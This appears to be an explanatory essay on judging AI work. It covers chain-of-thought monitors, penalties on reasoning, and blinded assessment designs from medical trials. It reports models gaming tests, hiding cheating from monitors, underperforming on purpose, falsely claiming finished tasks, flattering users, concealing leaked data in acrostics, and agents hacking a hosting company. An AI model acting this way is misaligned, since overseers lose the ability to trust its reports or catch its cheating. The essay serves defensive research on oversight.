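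Judges who saw only actions and answers did moderately well, those who saw only the reasoning did much better, and those who saw everything generally did best. But a final answer can contain an explanation, so the first group already saw some of the model's argument, and the comparison doesn't quite measure what a judge loses by seeing only the answer.

Thinking longer also helped the judges more when they could read the reasoning. This matters because extra time may be the only thing a weaker judge can add. Models that reasoned longer were usually easier to judge. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) suggests that a developer could sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons longer. The reasoning would be easier to check, but the model would be slightly less capable and use some extra computing time.

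Some of the scores are generous. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. Guan and colleagues can't tell which of the 85 answers in every 100 came from the hint, only that at least 60 did. They therefore give the judge full marks if it detects influence in 71% (60/85) of the cases where the model picks that answer. But if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise answers as it would without one, which also gives 85%, the hint caused 80 of the 85. A judge could then miss a quarter of those 80 and still get full marks.

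*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, caused by noise. Late in training, one model had almost stopped deliberately underperforming, so the judge was mostly looking at ordinary mistakes. This made the deliberate underperformance seem harder to detect than it had been earlier. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to decide which problems show a real effect, and calculate the score from the rest.

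### Reasoning and arguments addressed to a judge

A chain of thought can reveal more than an argument because it has a different job. A model that writes an explanation for a judge gains if the judge approves. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space, where the model can write what it likes without punishment and where training favors whatever helps it reach a good answer. (That stops being true if a developer also rewards or penalizes the reasoning.)

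In a small experiment, OpenAI researchers asked models follow-up questions about what they had just done, such as whether they had used a hint. Judges improved more when they could read the reasoning a model wrote before its reply than when they saw only the reply. The models were less forthcoming in their replies than in their reasoning.

Guan and colleagues also report a few cases from OpenAI's own training runs in which the judge was fooled by text in a model's final response that seemed designed to fool the model assigning the rewards. A judge who reads everything sees the AI's reasoning, but also whatever the AI says in its own favor.

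Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how often a model's answer leaves out an influence that its reasoning mentions. He gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint.

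| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| In the answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all the cases in which a model followed a hint. Among those where the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. The models varied widely, from 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

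In the models with the highest omission rates, most omissions were less worrying than they sound because the answer was just a letter, such as "C". Keyword matching may also exaggerate the gap, since the reasoning often ran to thousands of words and could easily include keywords such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" by chance. The study covers only cases where the model followed the hint. A model that mentions a hint and then rejects it would use the same keywords, so a judge who treated every mention as a sign of influence would raise many false alarms.

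Besides leaving something out, some answers added a new justification. One question was about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, and the hint pointed to the claim that they are less likely to get mineral deposits on the catheter. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow, which supported a different option. It followed the hint anyway, and wrote in its answer that diabetics produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer deposits. According to Young, this explanation appeared nowhere in the reasoning. A judge who read only the answer would have weighed an argument that had nothing to do with why the model chose that option.

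### Where the reasoning falls short

In 11.8% of Young's cases, neither text mentioned the hint. A chain of thought is more text the model produces, and the computation that determines the answer happens inside the network. The text is most informative when the model needs to write things down to do the task. Guan and colleagues found failures in tests where the model's tools didn't work and it pretended to have finished. Lying about this takes no planning, so the model didn't have to mention it in its reasoning. Judges also did badly at detecting when a model had agreed with a user to please the user.

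Some omissions don't matter. Guan and colleagues point out that a model doing long multiplication can skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a judge who already knows that can still follow the work. A judge needs the reasoning to reveal the property being judged, not to record the whole computation.

Newer models are revealing less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that judges who read Astra's reasoning still did substantially better than those who saw only its actions. But for most reasoning lengths, they did worse than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. In one test, the prompt for a medical case included the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. The guess influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning appeared to justify them on independent grounds. When Astra cheated on impossible programming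 tasks, it tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol more often said that it was bypassing a restriction.

Judges who saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but only partly because Astra was more open. In a few tests, Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, the researchers told both models to leak confidential figures. Astra was easier to catch because it usually hid the figures in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

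A judge can identify highly destructive behavior from a model's actions alone, as OpenAI notes, but can't easily tell from them whether the model did badly on purpose. That requires knowing the model's reasons, and a model that can work without writing anything down may leave no trace of them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a math problem the models could solve with no written reasoning, measuring difficulty by how long a problem takes a person. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol had the same rate on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

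OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for the causes. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect signs of how much a judge can learn from a model's reasoning, but the researchers expect the reasoning to become less informative as models grow more capable.

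## What happens to reasons once they are rewarded

A developer can also make a model's reasoning less informative by rewarding or penalizing it. Suppose the hospital trains its AI on whether a pharmacist likes the notes it writes while working. The remark that the code assumes kilograms worries the pharmacist, so notes that contain it get a lower reward, and after enough training the AI stops including it. The AI may have learned to check the units, or it may only have learned not to mention them, which gets the same reward with less work.

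Suppose one program in five is flawed, and the notes mention an unchecked assumption for 80% of the flawed programs and 10% of the sound ones. A pharmacist who finds such a remark should put the chance of a flaw at 67%, and one who finds none should put it at 5%. If training removes the remarks but leaves the programs as they were, the chance of a flaw is 20% for every program. A pharmacist who doesn't know about the training will still think a program with clean notes has only a 5% chance of being flawed.

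Reasoning that isn't itself rewarded is under less of this pressure. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that it can contain things that would lower an answer's score, such as a plan to cheat.

### What a monitor catches

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied OpenAI's most advanced model at the time while the company was training it to write code that passes tests. The model found two cheats that worked on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making tests count as skipped. Both left recognizable text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple search. They then checked how many of these cheats a monitor had caught. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model instructed to flag cheating.

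| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, final outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The researchers found few cheats that the monitor missed, but they didn't search systematically. A cheat that the reasoning never mentions would be hard for anyone to find.

### Penalizing the reasoning

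Since the monitor worked so well, a developer might want to use it in training. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model on the same kind of task. The model could edit the tests, although it had been instructed not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed once they restored the original tests.

When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated openly and more and more often. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case. The researchers then trained another copy that earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. This copy wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Its reasoning looked like ordinary work on the problem even when it went on to alter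 a test. A developer with no other measure of cheating would have seen the monitor stop flagging it and thought the penalty had worked.

The monitor in this experiment couldn't see the model's actions, and Baker and colleagues say it would have caught cheats this simple if it had seen them. More complicated cheats may also be hard to carry out without writing down a plan. The experiment therefore shows that the reasoning lost its value as evidence, but not that the cheating became impossible to detect. It also complicates the case for process-based oversight, because penalizing reasoning is a way of judging the steps.

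The researchers compared the penalty with a filter. For the filter, they let the model trained without the penalty try each task until the monitor accepted an attempt, up to 32 times. For about the first quarter of training, the penalized model produced more genuine solutions than the filtered one, without more accepted cheats. After that, its accepted cheats rose quickly, while the filter kept the other model's low. Midway through training, however, the unpenalized model often produced nothing acceptable in 32 attempts, though a hospital would probably prefer no program to one with hidden cheating.

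### Google's accidental penalty

Google accidentally ran a similar experiment, which Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

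Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in step with those signs, from 100 to 126. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. An evaluator would have seen a slight improvement by counting only the mentioned shortcuts, and a large one by counting suspicious words.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from only two runs. The effect was milder than in Baker and colleagues' experiment, since the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

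Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Google also finds Gemini 4 Argon itself harder to monitor than Google's earlier models, though Argon's reasoning is still legible. The small run doesn't show whether pressure on the reasoning contributed to the difficulty.

### Opaque reasoning without a penalty

A model's reasoning can lose its connection to the output even when nobody penalizes the reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports experiments with small models on three tasks, each with a shortcut that the reward couldn't detect. In the coding task, the model saw two tests, and a program that fitted only those two earned the full reward, though a third, held-out test could expose it. In the math task, any negative number counted as a correct answer. In the last task,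 the model had to translate theorems into Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even an empty one.

A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was taking the shortcut. When the model was rewarded only for the task, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on the math and Lean tasks. The model wrote what looked like a real attempt, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the shortcut. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor lowered the monitor's accuracy further on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, but then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

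This is probably because a model can answer with a negative number without working anything out. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing keeps the reasoning connected to the answer. The researchers had made the coding and math shortcuts easy to find by training on examples or giving hints, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

The opaque reasoning was still easy to read, and an AI judge gave it at least 3.9 out of 4 for legibility in every version. On the coding task, the judge's score for completeness rose from 0.8 to 1.7 when the researchers added the monitor's reward, although the monitor had become less accurate. A developer who checked only whether the reasoning was clear and complete would have been reassured by a model that was harder to monitor.

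### A reward for reasoning that predicts the output

The same researchers found a reward that kept the reasoning informative. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the extra reward for attempt i is based on

log π(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>i</sub>) − log [(1/16) Σ<sub>k</sub> π(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>k</sub>)],

where x is the prompt, z<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's reasoning, o<sub>i</sub> is its output, and π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model produces output o after reasoning z. The difference is large if an attempt's own reasoning makes its output much more likely than the reasoning from the other attempts would. Suppose a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 on average across all 16. The difference is then log 8, or about 2.1. Generic reasoning that suits every program equally well scores zero.

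This reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning sounds good, so an admission of cheating can earn as much as an account of honest work. But if the model also loses reward when the monitor flags a problem, cheating becomes unattractive, because any reasoning that predicts it will probably alert the monitor.

When the researchers combined the two with the task reward, cheating disappeared on the coding task and never appeared on the math task. On both tasks, the monitor became about as accurate as when the researchers directly rewarded reasoning that led it to the right verdict. Unlike that direct method, the new reward doesn't require knowing which attempts were cheats. On the Lean task, cheating became less common but didn't stop.

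A model could try to game this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained a larger model on difficult science questions. When they told the model in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. Their estimate of how much the reasoning reveals about the output also rose, from 0.051 to 0.064. The researchers say this difference isn't meaningful, but it is about as large as the difference between this reward and ordinary training (0.051 against 0.039). A model that understood its own training might game the reward more than the main experiments suggest.

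In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to repair reasoning that had already become opaque. They started with a model that had learned to cheat on the coding task while evading a monitor, which caught only 1.4% of its cheats. They trained it further to write reasoning that predicted its output, with no feedback from any monitor. They also penalized changes in which outputs followed a given piece of reasoning, so that the model couldn't easily give old words a new private meaning. Afterwards the monitor still missed most of the cheats, but it caught 37.4% of them, with false alarms on 3.9% of the other attempts. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain, because a model rewarded only for length wrote about as much and the monitor still caught few of its cheats.

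*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also reports that several training methods, including one that based rewards on a monitor, generally made models easier to monitor, though its two measures of monitorability sometimes disagreed on individual tasks. These results suggest that a developer can reward reasoning without ruining it, but not by rewarding reasoning that a judge likes.

### Watching an expert's decisions

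Economists have studied a similar problem with experts who care about their reputations. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between watching what an expert does and watching the results.

Prat's main example can be told as a story about fund managers. A stock is equally likely to rise or fall, and a manager gets a private hint before deciding whether to buy it. Half the managers are good. A good manager's hint is always right about a stock that will rise, but random about one that will fall. A bad manager's hints are always random. Managers don't know which type they are, and they want investors to think they are good.

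If an investor sees only whether the decision was right, managers do best by following their hints, and are right 5/8 of the time. A right decision raises the investor's estimate that the manager is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's paper gives 2/5 for the last figure, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3. The argument works either way.)

Now suppose the investor also sees what the manager did. If managers still followed their hints, the investor would estimate the chance that a manager is good as follows.

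| | Stock rises | Stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| Manager bought | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Manager stayed out | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying never looks worse than staying out, and looks much better if the stock rises, so even a manager whose hint favors staying out will want to buy. Managers then make the same choice whatever their hints, and are right only half the time. The investor gets worse decisions and learns nothing about which managers are good.

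Watching does this harm only if one hint is much stronger evidence of a manager's ability than the other. If good managers also got the right hint about at least three-quarters of falling stocks, managers could follow their hints even while the investor watched, and the investor would learn more by watching. Once a manager has made a decision, seeing it always helps the investor, so an investor who wants honest decisions has to commit in advance not to look.

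Prat also shows that investors can safely watch decisions more closely when they are more likely to see the consequences, because a manager who ignores a hint then risks a visible failure. This complicates the case for process-based oversight, which is most attractive for work such as pension reform, where the consequences come late.

Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that watching consequences can also lead to worse decisions when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose a batch of medicine is 95% likely to be safe. An inspector who mainly wants to be proved right will approve it, even if the 5% chance of poisoning patients is a good reason not to.

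Like the fund manager, a trained model can favor what wins approval over what it has found out. If reviewers like standard code, the hospital's AI might write a standard program that assumes weights are in kilograms, even though it has seen signs in the records that they are in pounds. The AI doesn't need to plan this, as a manager would, because training makes whatever behavior scores well more common.

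But Prat's investor sees the manager's decisions and never the reasoning behind them, so the closer comparison is between answer-only and outcome-only judging. The investor also can't observe those decisions without affecting the manager's incentives, because the investor's opinion is the manager's reward. A developer, by contrast, can read a model's reasoning without using it to set the reward.

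### Separating the reward from the reader

A developer could therefore have one judge set the reward using only test results or the answer, while a separate reader sees everything, including the reasoning. The reader could reject work, stop the training or call in a person, but wouldn't affect the reward. The critics that learned to exploit a judge did so because its votes decided their reward, and a model would have no such incentive to fool this reader.

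Such a reader could also be valuable after training. Davies and Bearman mention an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

It is hard to keep the reader from influencing the reward. If a developer discards every attempt the reader flags and trains on the rest, the reader is in effect setting the reward. Even fixing the weaknesses the reader finds could have a slight effect like this. Suppose a model has ten ways to cheat and discusses eight of them openly. Once the developer blocks those eight, only the two it doesn't discuss openly are left, and further training may make them more common. Baker and colleagues fixed weaknesses this way while training OpenAI's model. They had seen no evidence of the effect, but thought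 it needed study.

Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning. They also worry that showing the reasoning to users would pressure developers to make it look safe. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by another model instead.

A developer who leaves the reasoning unrewarded also gives up some improvements, such as the extra genuine solutions that Baker and colleagues' penalized model wrote early in training. They call this loss a "monitorability tax" and think it may be worth accepting. Korbak and colleagues are open to exceptions, for example if supervising the reasoning made a model behave much better and its reasoning only slightly less revealing. But a developer can't establish that from the reasoning itself, because a monitor that reads it would stop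 raising alarms even if the model had only stopped mentioning its cheating. The developer would need a separate measure of cheating, such as a test the model has never seen.

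## Combining judges who hear the arguments with judges who do not

A judge who has heard an AI's arguments can't tell from their own verdict whether the arguments informed them or only persuaded them. Comparing that verdict with one made without hearing the arguments helps, whether the second verdict comes from a different judge or from the same judge beforehand. A developer can also have the parts that nobody can check removed before the judge hears the arguments.

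### A verdict before the argument and another after it

At the hospital, a pharmacist would first get the dosing program without the AI's explanation. The pharmacist reads the code, approves or rejects it, writes down a confidence from 0 to 100, and lists any doubts. The hospital locks this record. Then the pharmacist reads the explanation and gives a second verdict. If it differs from the first, the pharmacist has to name the fact that changed the verdict and say where someone else can check it.

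If a pharmacist approved the program but rejected it after reading the remark about kilograms, the pharmacist can point to the old clinic's records, and a colleague can confirm the problem by weighing one child. If the pharmacist had instead objected to a line of code, then dropped the objection because the explanation sounded thorough, the colleague would have no fact to check, and the hospital should keep the objection.

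Under this rule, the judge can always raise a new concern in response to an argument, but can drop an earlier one only because of a confirmed fact. The judge still learns about flaws from the argument, but is much less likely to be talked out of correct concerns. However, the judge also keeps mistaken concerns when no available fact would settle them, so the hospital will turn down some sound programs.

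Recording confidence is useful because unsure people are easier to persuade. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people who started with a right answer but at most 40% confidence gave it up 40.7% of the time after hearing a single adviser. Those who started with at least 70% confidence gave it up 26.7% of the time.

When a judge changes their verdict after hearing an argument, the argument may not be the reason. In 225 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the adviser defended the answer that the person had already chosen. In about 31 of these (14%), the person switched to the other answer, which nobody had argued for. The adviser's case may have seemed weak, or the person may have thought again. To measure the effect of reconsidering alone, researchers need a comparison group that reconsiders for the same length of time without hearing an argument.

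People may also stick to an answer because they have written it down. Asking a different question the second time can avoid this. Carro and colleagues did so to test whether people could apply what they had learned. For example, they might ask about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s before the debate, and afterwards whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners had existed could answer the second question correctly without contradicting their first answer. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

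### One group that hears the arguments and one that does not

The hospital could instead randomly divide its pharmacists into two groups and give both the same programs, instructions and time. Only one group gets the AI's explanations, and the groups don't talk to each other. An AI judge can serve in both groups, since it doesn't remember the other run. A person who has read the explanation for a program can't then judge that program as if they hadn't, but they can judge half of the programs with explanations and half without.

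If the hospital already knows which programs are flawed, it can use the group without explanations as a baseline for measuring how much the explanations persuade judges. In the invented results below, each group judges 100 sound programs and 100 flawed ones.

| Group | Sound programs accepted | Flawed programs accepted | Correct verdicts out of 200 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard no arguments | 70 | 40 | 130 | 0.78 |
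| Heard arguments that informed them | 85 | 25 | 160 | 1.71 |
| Heard arguments that only made them readier to accept | 85 | 60 | 125 | 0.78 |

Either kind of argument leads the judges to accept 15 more sound programs, so a developer who checked only sound work would see the same improvement in both cases. But informed judges accept fewer flawed programs and lenient judges accept more, so discriminability (d′) rises only for the informed judges. On average, Cai and colleagues' judges resembled those in the bottom row.

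Real results will often be a mixture, and small effects take many verdicts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of flawed programs from 40% to 50%, the hospital would need nearly 400 verdicts on flawed programs from each group, if the verdicts were independent.

### Work whose quality nobody knows

Now suppose the hospital gives both groups 100 new programs, and the group that reads the explanations accepts ten more than the other. The explanations probably had an effect, but the totals don't show whether the ten are sound programs that the other group wrongly rejected or flawed ones that it rightly rejected. Equal totals wouldn't prove that the explanations had no effect, since they might have led the group to accept five programs it would otherwise have rejected and to reject five it would otherwise have accepted.

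Disagreements between the two groups of judges show where an expensive check is likely to be worthwhile. If the groups disagree about 15 programs, the hospital can test those 15 on patients whom a nurse has just weighed. It should also test a few programs that both groups accepted, because neither group will catch a flaw that is hard to see in the code and missing from the explanation.

For everything it can't test, the hospital has to assume that arguments affect judges as they did on the programs with known answers. That assumption holds only if the programs it can't test are similar in several ways to the ones with known answers.

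Developers have to measure the effect of explanations on a subject similar to the one being judged. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, plain explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 8.2 points for charts, but by 20.9 points for pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. A developer who had measured the effect only on charts would have underestimated it for those pictures by more than half.

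The flaws have to be similar too, which is harder to arrange. Known flaws are ones that somebody was able to find. Programs of unknown quality may contain flaws that nobody at the hospital could find, and a good argument may mislead judges much more easily about those.

The AI should also argue the same way about the test programs as about the others. If it can recognize the test programs, it may argue more honestly about them. Further training can also change its arguments, so the hospital would have to repeat the measurement after each round. Cai and colleagues found almost the same average effect when a different model wrote the plain explanations (12.4 points instead of 12.7), but nobody had trained either model to win over these judges.

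The judges shouldn't know which programs are tests, and flawed programs should be about as common in the tests as in real work. Pharmacists who notice that half the programs are flawed will become more suspicious than they would be at work.

### Blinded assessors in medical trials

Medicine has long used judges who are deliberately kept uninformed. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to a new treatment or to something else for comparison. A blinded assessor judges how each patient did, for instance whether a wound has healed, without knowing which treatment the patient got.

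Some trials have used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same outcome, usually in the same patients, much like the two groups of pharmacists. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. It compared the assessors' odds ratios, which are the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds under the comparison. A lower ratio makes the new treatment look better. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. With that average difference, if blinded assessors produced an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would produce 0.51.

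A larger pool of 43 trials, including newer ones and some that measured outcomes on a scale, gives a ratio of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92). The average bias therefore looks somewhat smaller than it did in 2012, but the evidence for it is firmer. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a similar ratio, 0.73, for outcomes measured as the time until an event.

The unblinded assessors in the 2012 review were more lenient than the blinded ones, especially toward patients on the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures in that group and 18% fewer among comparison patients. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded estimates of the treatment's effect. So a developer shouldn't conclude that an AI's arguments are harmless just because judges who hear them and judges who don't agree about most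 work.

Comparisons between different trials give a different result. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that didn't. For subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01, with an uncertainty range of 0.86 to 1.18, so they found no sign of bias, though they still recommend blinding. Trials that blind their assessors also differ in other ways, and in this sample they had three times the odds of properly concealing which treatment the next patient would get. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that such differences should normally make blinding look more important than it is, so they don't easily explain the result.

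The comparisons within trials are probably the better guide, because both kinds of assessor judged largely the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also treats them as more reliable. They may overstate the bias in an average trial, though, since most of these trials had highly subjective outcomes. The ratios also ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in one trial the assessors seem to have favored the comparison treatment. Because of this variation, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average ratio to correct any single trial's results. For the same reason, an average over many AI judges is a poor correction for any one of them.

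Blinded assessors still see a great deal of evidence. *Partial oral antibiotic treatment for bacterial brain abscess* describes a trial comparing antibiotics given partly as pills with antibiotics given into a vein. The assessors read patients' records with the treatment blacked out, along with any mention of inserting a catheter, which would reveal the treatment. A blinded specialist reads the brain scans. In *Comparison of efficacy of a 7-day versus a 14-day course*, a trial of treatment for infected newborns, doctors record outcomes on a detachable part of the form labeled only with a serial number. The assessor receives that part and may ask for more information, which the hospital must first anonymize.

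Blinding can fail when the assessor sees too much information. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* gives its committee the full files from heart departments and warns that these will sometimes reveal which group a patient is in.

An assessor checking whether a wound has healed loses little by not knowing the name of the treatment, because the name usually doesn't help them judge the healing. An AI's argument, however, may contain useful information, such as the remark about kilograms. The medical evidence supports hiding things that sway a judge without informing them, but it doesn't justify hiding a remark that does inform them.

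### Passing on only claims that someone can check

An AI's argument is harder to redact than a patient's record, because one sentence can both inform and persuade. But a filter can separate checkable claims from uncheckable ones.

At the hospital, a person or another model would filter the explanation by splitting it into single claims and asking where someone could check each one. The claim "The code assumes that all weights are in kilograms" would be kept, with the line number and a suggestion to look at records from every clinic. The filter would remove "This version is far more robust" because no line or record would settle it. Someone other than the judge would then check the remaining claims. The judge would get a list of claims marked true, false or unchecked, and could ask for more information through the same filter, like the assessor in the trial with newborns.

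True claims can still mislead by what they leave out, as in Geanakoplos's example of an AI that lists only what is right with each program. Omissions are easier to notice if the AI has to fill in a fixed form. For every program, the hospital could ask which units it assumes, how it rounds, which records the AI tested it on, and how many versions the AI tried. An AI with nothing good to report about the units would then have to lie or leave that answer blank.

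Showing a judge where to look can also backfire. On a further set of images, Cai and colleagues' judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw an explanation alone, and 50.3% when a red box also marked the object that the answer named. The box was in the right place even when the answer was wrong, and the judges may have taken it as confirmation. A filter might avoid this by turning each pointer into a neutral question, such as "What units do these records use?", though Cai and colleagues didn't test that. It also matters that someone does the checking, as the judges did in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs of models.

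Filtering suits the dosing program better than a pension reform, because the case for a reform may depend on how dozens of uncertain claims fit together. A list of only the checkable claims could leave out most of that reasoning.

### Having someone else restate the case

For such work, an independent person or model can restate the AI's whole argument, keeping its claims, its evidence and the links between them but leaving out compliments, urgency and expressions of confidence. A second person compares the restatement with the original to make sure nothing important is missing. The judge reads only the restatement.

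Rewriting the AI's arguments before judges hear them should reduce the effect of rhetorical devices like those in Liu and colleagues' detective debates. Cai and colleagues' judges were swayed as much by plain explanations as by persuasive ones. Rewriting would have done little for them, because a plausible bad reason remains plausible when reworded.

The restater has also heard the argument and may pass its influence on to the judge. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes the same problem in medicine. A blinded committee sometimes needs a written account of a patient's symptoms, and if only an unblinded person can write it, the account may bias the committee. A restater who uses both the AI's case and a critic's objections is less likely to favor one side, and each AI can point out omissions before the judge reads the result.

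### Which arrangement suits which task

These arrangements take time, and some tasks don't need any of them. The matches below between tasks and arrangements are judgments based on the evidence so far, since no experiment has compared all the arrangements on the same work.

| Task | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number or proving a theorem in Lean | Run the check, and read the AI's remarks only about what the formal statement means | The check settles everything except whether the statement is the right one |
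| Designing a protein that binds to a target | Judge by the laboratory measurement alone | A failed design costs little |
| Grading thousands of similar answers | Compare judges with and without arguments on known answers, then use the better arrangement | There are enough answers to measure what the arguments do |
| Approving the dosing program | Record verdicts before and after the explanation, and let only confirmed facts cancel an alarm | Results may look perfect for months, but someone can check the units in a day |
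| Reviewing a company's software security | Get a second review from someone who hasn't read the first, then check the claims on which they differ | A year without a break-in is weak evidence, and the first report could steer the second search |
| Choosing a pension reform | Hear a debate that someone else has restated, with verdicts before and after | Results come too late, and a judge without arguments would have little to go on |
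| Deciding whether a future AI is safe | Do the same, and have a separate group judge the experiments without the AI's interpretation | Nobody can wait for the outcome, and the AI's interpretation may hide a weak experiment |
| Rewarding a model in training | Use hidden tests, or a judge who hears a critic if there are none, and give the chain of thought to a separate reader | The model learns to exploit whatever sways the judge who sets its reward |
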